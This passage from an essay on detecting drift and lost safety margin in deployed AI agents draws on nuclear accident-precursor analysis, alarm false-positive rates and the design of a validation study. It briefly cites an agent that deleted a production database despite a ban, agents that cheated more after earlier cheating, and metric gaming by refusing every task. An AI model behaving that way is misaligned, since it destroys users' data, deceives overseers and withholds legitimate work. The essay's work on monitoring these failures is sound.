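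Most models coped well when the researchers injected tool faults with a probability of 20%. A high score at one fault rate doesn't show how much worse conditions could get before the agent failed. An operator could raise the fault rate until the agent's success rate dropped below an agreed level, then repeat the test every month. If the fault rate at which the agent failed fell from 60% to 35%, the agent would have lost safety margin even if it performed equally well at 20%.

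These metrics have not yet met the first requirement. Rabanser and colleagues recommend re-running tests at regular intervals to catch unnoticed decline, but their study compares different models instead of following deployed systems. They also argue that their metrics could have exposed three real failures before release, including the Replit deletion. For example, testing the Replit agent with reworded instructions might have shown whether it would still obey a ban on deleting the database. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the failures afterward and did not test the systems involved. With twelve metrics to choose from, an analyst could probably find one to fit almost any failure.

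Operators also need to know how much an agent's behaviour varies when nothing is wrong. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeatedly sent identical prompts to two small models, using the setting that should produce the least variation. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Slightly rewording the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%. Nicholson compared only the wording of the answers, so many of them may have meant the same thing. An alarm that treated every change of wording as drift would often go off when nothing was wrong.

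Some evidence suggests that advance warning is possible within a single conversation. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite a study in which Li, Krishnan and Padman followed models through conversations designed to make them contradict themselves. Abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the risk of a contradiction, and a statistical model could give a warning before the first one. The same signal may not work over months of ordinary use.

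### Are the data behind the Agent Stability Index real?

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a single score for the stability of a group of agents, called the Agent Stability Index. It combines twelve measurements, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable. Responses count for 30% of the total, tool use and coordination between agents for 25% each, and "behavioral boundaries" for 20%. The last group covers output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. The index is calculated over periods of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three such periods in a row.

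In 847 simulated workflows, Rath reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and that drifting systems completed 51% of their tasks compared with 87% for stable ones. The simulation also supplied the correct answers. Rath states this clearly in the abstract, but the limitations section is more confusing because it refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months, as if Rath had observed real systems.

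The simulation shows what would happen if agents drifted as Rath assumes. It gives no evidence of how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it. Vaid's experiments are better evidence for part of the idea, because agents that had already cheated in a conversation were much more likely to cheat than fresh agents were.

The index has a clear alarm level, but the way it combines measurements could hide a serious problem. Suppose everything in the behavioural-boundaries group falls to zero and all the other measurements stay perfect. The index is then

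0.30 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80,

which is above the alarm level. People could be correcting the agents constantly without setting it off. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving safety out of their overall score, because an average could conceal rare but catastrophic actions. An operator who wanted to use Rath's measurements could likewise give each one its own alarm.

### How close did the plant come?

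Nuclear regulators have a more direct way of measuring lost safety margin. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC set up a programme to find accident precursors, which are events or faults that could have led to reactor core damage. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations, one for equipment that was broken or unavailable and one for events such as a power cut.

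For a fault, analysts estimate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant normally has a one in 100,000 chance of core damage per year, and a broken emergency generator raises that to three in 100,000. If nobody notices for 93 days, the added probability is

(0.00003 − 0.00001) × 93/365 ≈ 0.000005,

or five in a million. NRC counts anything from one in a million upwards as a precursor. If staff had found the same fault within a week, it would have fallen below that level. The calculation therefore measures a latent condition by how long it lasted as well as by how dangerous it was.

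For an event, analysts take it as given and estimate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed. Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two generators is out of service. If the other generator fails 2% of the time, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in 5% of cases, the probability of core damage is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

With both generators available and failing independently, the figure would have been 0.00002, or 50 times lower. In a real case in 1996, the Catawba plant in South Carolina lost outside power during a storm, and a breaker kept one generator from supplying its circuit for almost two and a half hours. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at about one in 500.

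Analysts also score faults together when they overlap in time. This addresses the problem in Rasmussen's account of drift, where each department sees the weakness in its own defence but nobody sees the joint risk. One of the highest scores on the NRC's list, about one in 170, went to the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. That score combined damage to the reactor vessel's head with possible faults in the emergency sump and pumps.

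The results show why counting precursors is not enough. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes how analysts screened 165 event reports, studied 24 more closely and found nine precursors. An inspection found a tenth. American plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two accounted for about 65% of the total estimated risk. NRC found no upward trend and took this as a sign that its oversight was working. But at about seven precursors a year, chance alone would typically move the annual count by two or three, so a modest rise would be hard to detect.

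NRC's estimates come from models and are difficult to check against accidents. Three Mile Island is the only event NRC excludes from its list of the most serious precursors for having actually damaged the core. To test whether one-in-500 events lead to core damage one time in 500, analysts would need thousands of such events. The estimates are more useful for ranking faults than as exact probabilities.

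### What would an AI version need?

A similar calculation is possible for an agent. Suppose a company's agents carry out 200 tasks a day, one task in 10,000 produces a mistaken delete command, and one such deletion in ten is permanent. If the agents can reach an overly powerful token for 90 days, the chance of losing data permanently is

1 − (1 − 200 × 0.0001 × 0.1)^90 ≈ 16%.

If someone removes the token after two days, the chance is 0.4%. The company would have a measure of the weakness even if no deletion ever happened.

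Few AI companies could supply those numbers. The NRC has a risk model for each plant, and the law requires plants to report certain events. AI companies haven't agreed on an equivalent of core damage, and they have no standard models of how their systems reach it. Pan and colleagues also point out that records of AI failures rarely include exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work.

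Reports from self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019 show why exposure matters. Waymo reported 224 disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, and Zoox reported 58. But Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083. Disengagements are also an imperfect indicator of danger, because none is recorded if a car behaves dangerously and nobody takes over. An operator distracted by her phone, as in the Tempe crash, would take over too rarely.

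Two further problems are specific to modern AI. Companies often change a system's model, instructions or tools, and Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about the old configuration may then no longer apply. They also cite research showing that agents running on the same model tend to fail together, so analysts can't multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that they all fail.

A company could start with one type of loss, such as permanent deletion of customer data, and a few defences that it can test. For example, it could delete scratch files and measure how often the undo function restores them. Even a rough model would let it decide which weaknesses to repair first.

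### Warning signs in an organisation

The table lists five measurements that need no statistical model and that a company could collect from its own records. The levels are only examples, and each company would have to set its own.

| Indicator | What to record | Example of a level and an action | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to action | Time until staff stop the activity or show that the alert is false | Over 30 minutes: pause the activity automatically | Close alerts without investigating |
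| Open safety exceptions | Their number, age and approver | Older than 90 days: require approval from another team | Weaken the rule so that nobody needs an exception |
| Repeated anomalies | Faults that return after a repair | Third occurrence: stop until someone finds the cause | Record each one under a new name |
| Shared credentials | How many separate systems each credential opens | Opens both test and live systems: replace it | Issue separate credentials with the same access |
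| Common dependencies | Essential services that would stop if one provider failed | No tested alternative: run a practice outage | Count two resellers of one model as two providers |

Response time can measure safety margin directly if a company compares it with the time available. At PocketOS, the data was gone in nine seconds, so no human response could have been fast enough. If deletions can be undone for 48 hours, a team that takes six hours to notice a bad one has 42 hours to spare. If its response time rises to 30 hours, it has only 18 hours left, even though it has not lost any data. The slowest responses matter most, because a team could handle nine alerts in ten minutes each, leave the tenth for two weeks and still report a median of ten minutes.

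NRC's annual report gives some support for tracking repeated anomalies and weak procedures. When inspectors found a plant's operator at fault and the fault greatly affected the risk, the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting known problems. But this finding comes from working backwards from precursors. To find out whether ineffective correction programmes predict precursors, NRC would have to compare plants with ineffective programmes to plants with effective ones.

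Organisational indicators would also miss some faults. After a generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, NRC concluded that no failing by the operator had caused it. The failure still raised the probability of core damage at one reactor by one in 100,000. Voluntary reports at US airlines may follow accidents instead of warning of them. NRC (2024) describes performance indicators as one source of evidence alongside inspections.

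The case for counting shared credentials and common dependencies depends less on whether the counts predict incidents. In 2024, one broken generator counted as a precursor for both reactors at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. A credential that opens both test and live systems is likewise a weakness, whether or not companies with many such credentials have more incidents, and a company has enough reason to replace it if doing so is easy.

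A company can only count the dependencies it knows about. A bank might know that it uses two AI providers but not that both depend on the same cloud service. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between agents from different organisations can lead to failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

### Why most alarms would be false

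Most alarms in the drone example were false, and even a much more accurate indicator has the same problem when few systems are near failure. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 systems, 1% of which are near failure. Its indicator flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. It finds 90 of the 100 systems near failure, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. The share of alarms that are right is

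90/(90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

| Systems near failure | Healthy systems wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Like the drone alarm, an alarm that is right 15% of the time could justify an inspection or a temporary cut in an agent's permissions, but probably not an immediate shutdown. Pan and colleagues recommend matching the response to the severity of the risk, starting with extra logging, then requiring human approval, and finally isolating the system.

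The company could raise the figure by monitoring only the agents that can do irreversible damage, if a larger share of those agents are near failure. It could also check each flagged system with a second indicator. If the second is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, 77% of the systems that both flag will be near failure, but the company will find only 81 of the 100 systems near failure. Two indicators that rely on the same logs would help less, because their errors would often coincide.

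Frequent monitoring produces more false alarms. If a healthy system has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each month, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Staff may start to ignore alarms if six in seven are false, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about faulty training tasks. Rath's rule of waiting for three low readings in a row would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

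### When people manage the number

Once managers reward good readings on an indicator, people can improve the readings without improving safety. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores while leaving the underlying faults in place. In an extreme case, an agent that refuses every task would score 1 on their consistency metric and would probably break no rules.

A company can make its measures harder to game by pairing each one with another that would get worse if the first were gamed. It could report consistency with accuracy, and response time with the share of closed alerts that a second reviewer would have kept open. It should also keep some test tasks out of training, as with tests for harmful inputs.

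Independent checks matter for the same reason. One of the ten precursors NRC found in 2024, a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, had no event report and was discovered through an inspection. A programme that relied only on plants' own reports would have missed it. NRC also keeps its precursor analysts independent of the staff who license plants. Similarly, an AI company could have someone outside the product team calculate its indicators, and could avoid tying bonuses to them.

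### Designing a validation study

A study of deployed systems could show which of these indicators give real warning. As in the study of organisational drift proposed earlier, researchers would fix their definitions in advance and follow every system, whether or not it had an incident. They would choose the indicators and alarm levels beforehand, then take the same measurements from each system weekly for a year. They would also record the number of tasks, every change to the model or its tools, and normal variation in each indicator.

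At the end, reviewers who had not seen the indicators would decide which systems had incidents. The researchers would then report:

- the share of incidents that an alarm preceded
- the number of false alarms per system per year
- the lead time, from the first alarm to the incident
- whether the indicator did better than simple alternatives, such as accuracy or the amount of use

An alarm should count as a success only if it leaves time to act. If a company needs two days to investigate, a warning one hour before an incident is a miss. The researchers should also limit how early an alarm can come and still count, because an indicator that goes off every month will eventually precede an incident.

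The study would have to be large. If 3% of systems have an incident in a year, 1,000 systems would produce about 30 incidents. If an indicator caught 90% of them, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 138 incidents, or about 4,600 systems. If many of the systems ran on the same model and failed together, the researchers would need more systems. If they also counted near misses, they would have to report them separately, since an indicator might predict small problems and miss large ones.

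If an operator responds to an alarm and prevents an incident, that alarm will look false in the data. The researchers could avoid this by hiding the readings from operators during the study, though they would have to disclose any immediate danger. They could then run a second trial in which a random half of the operators receive the alarms. If the alarms reduced the incident rate from 3% to 2%, the trial would need about 3,800 systems in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
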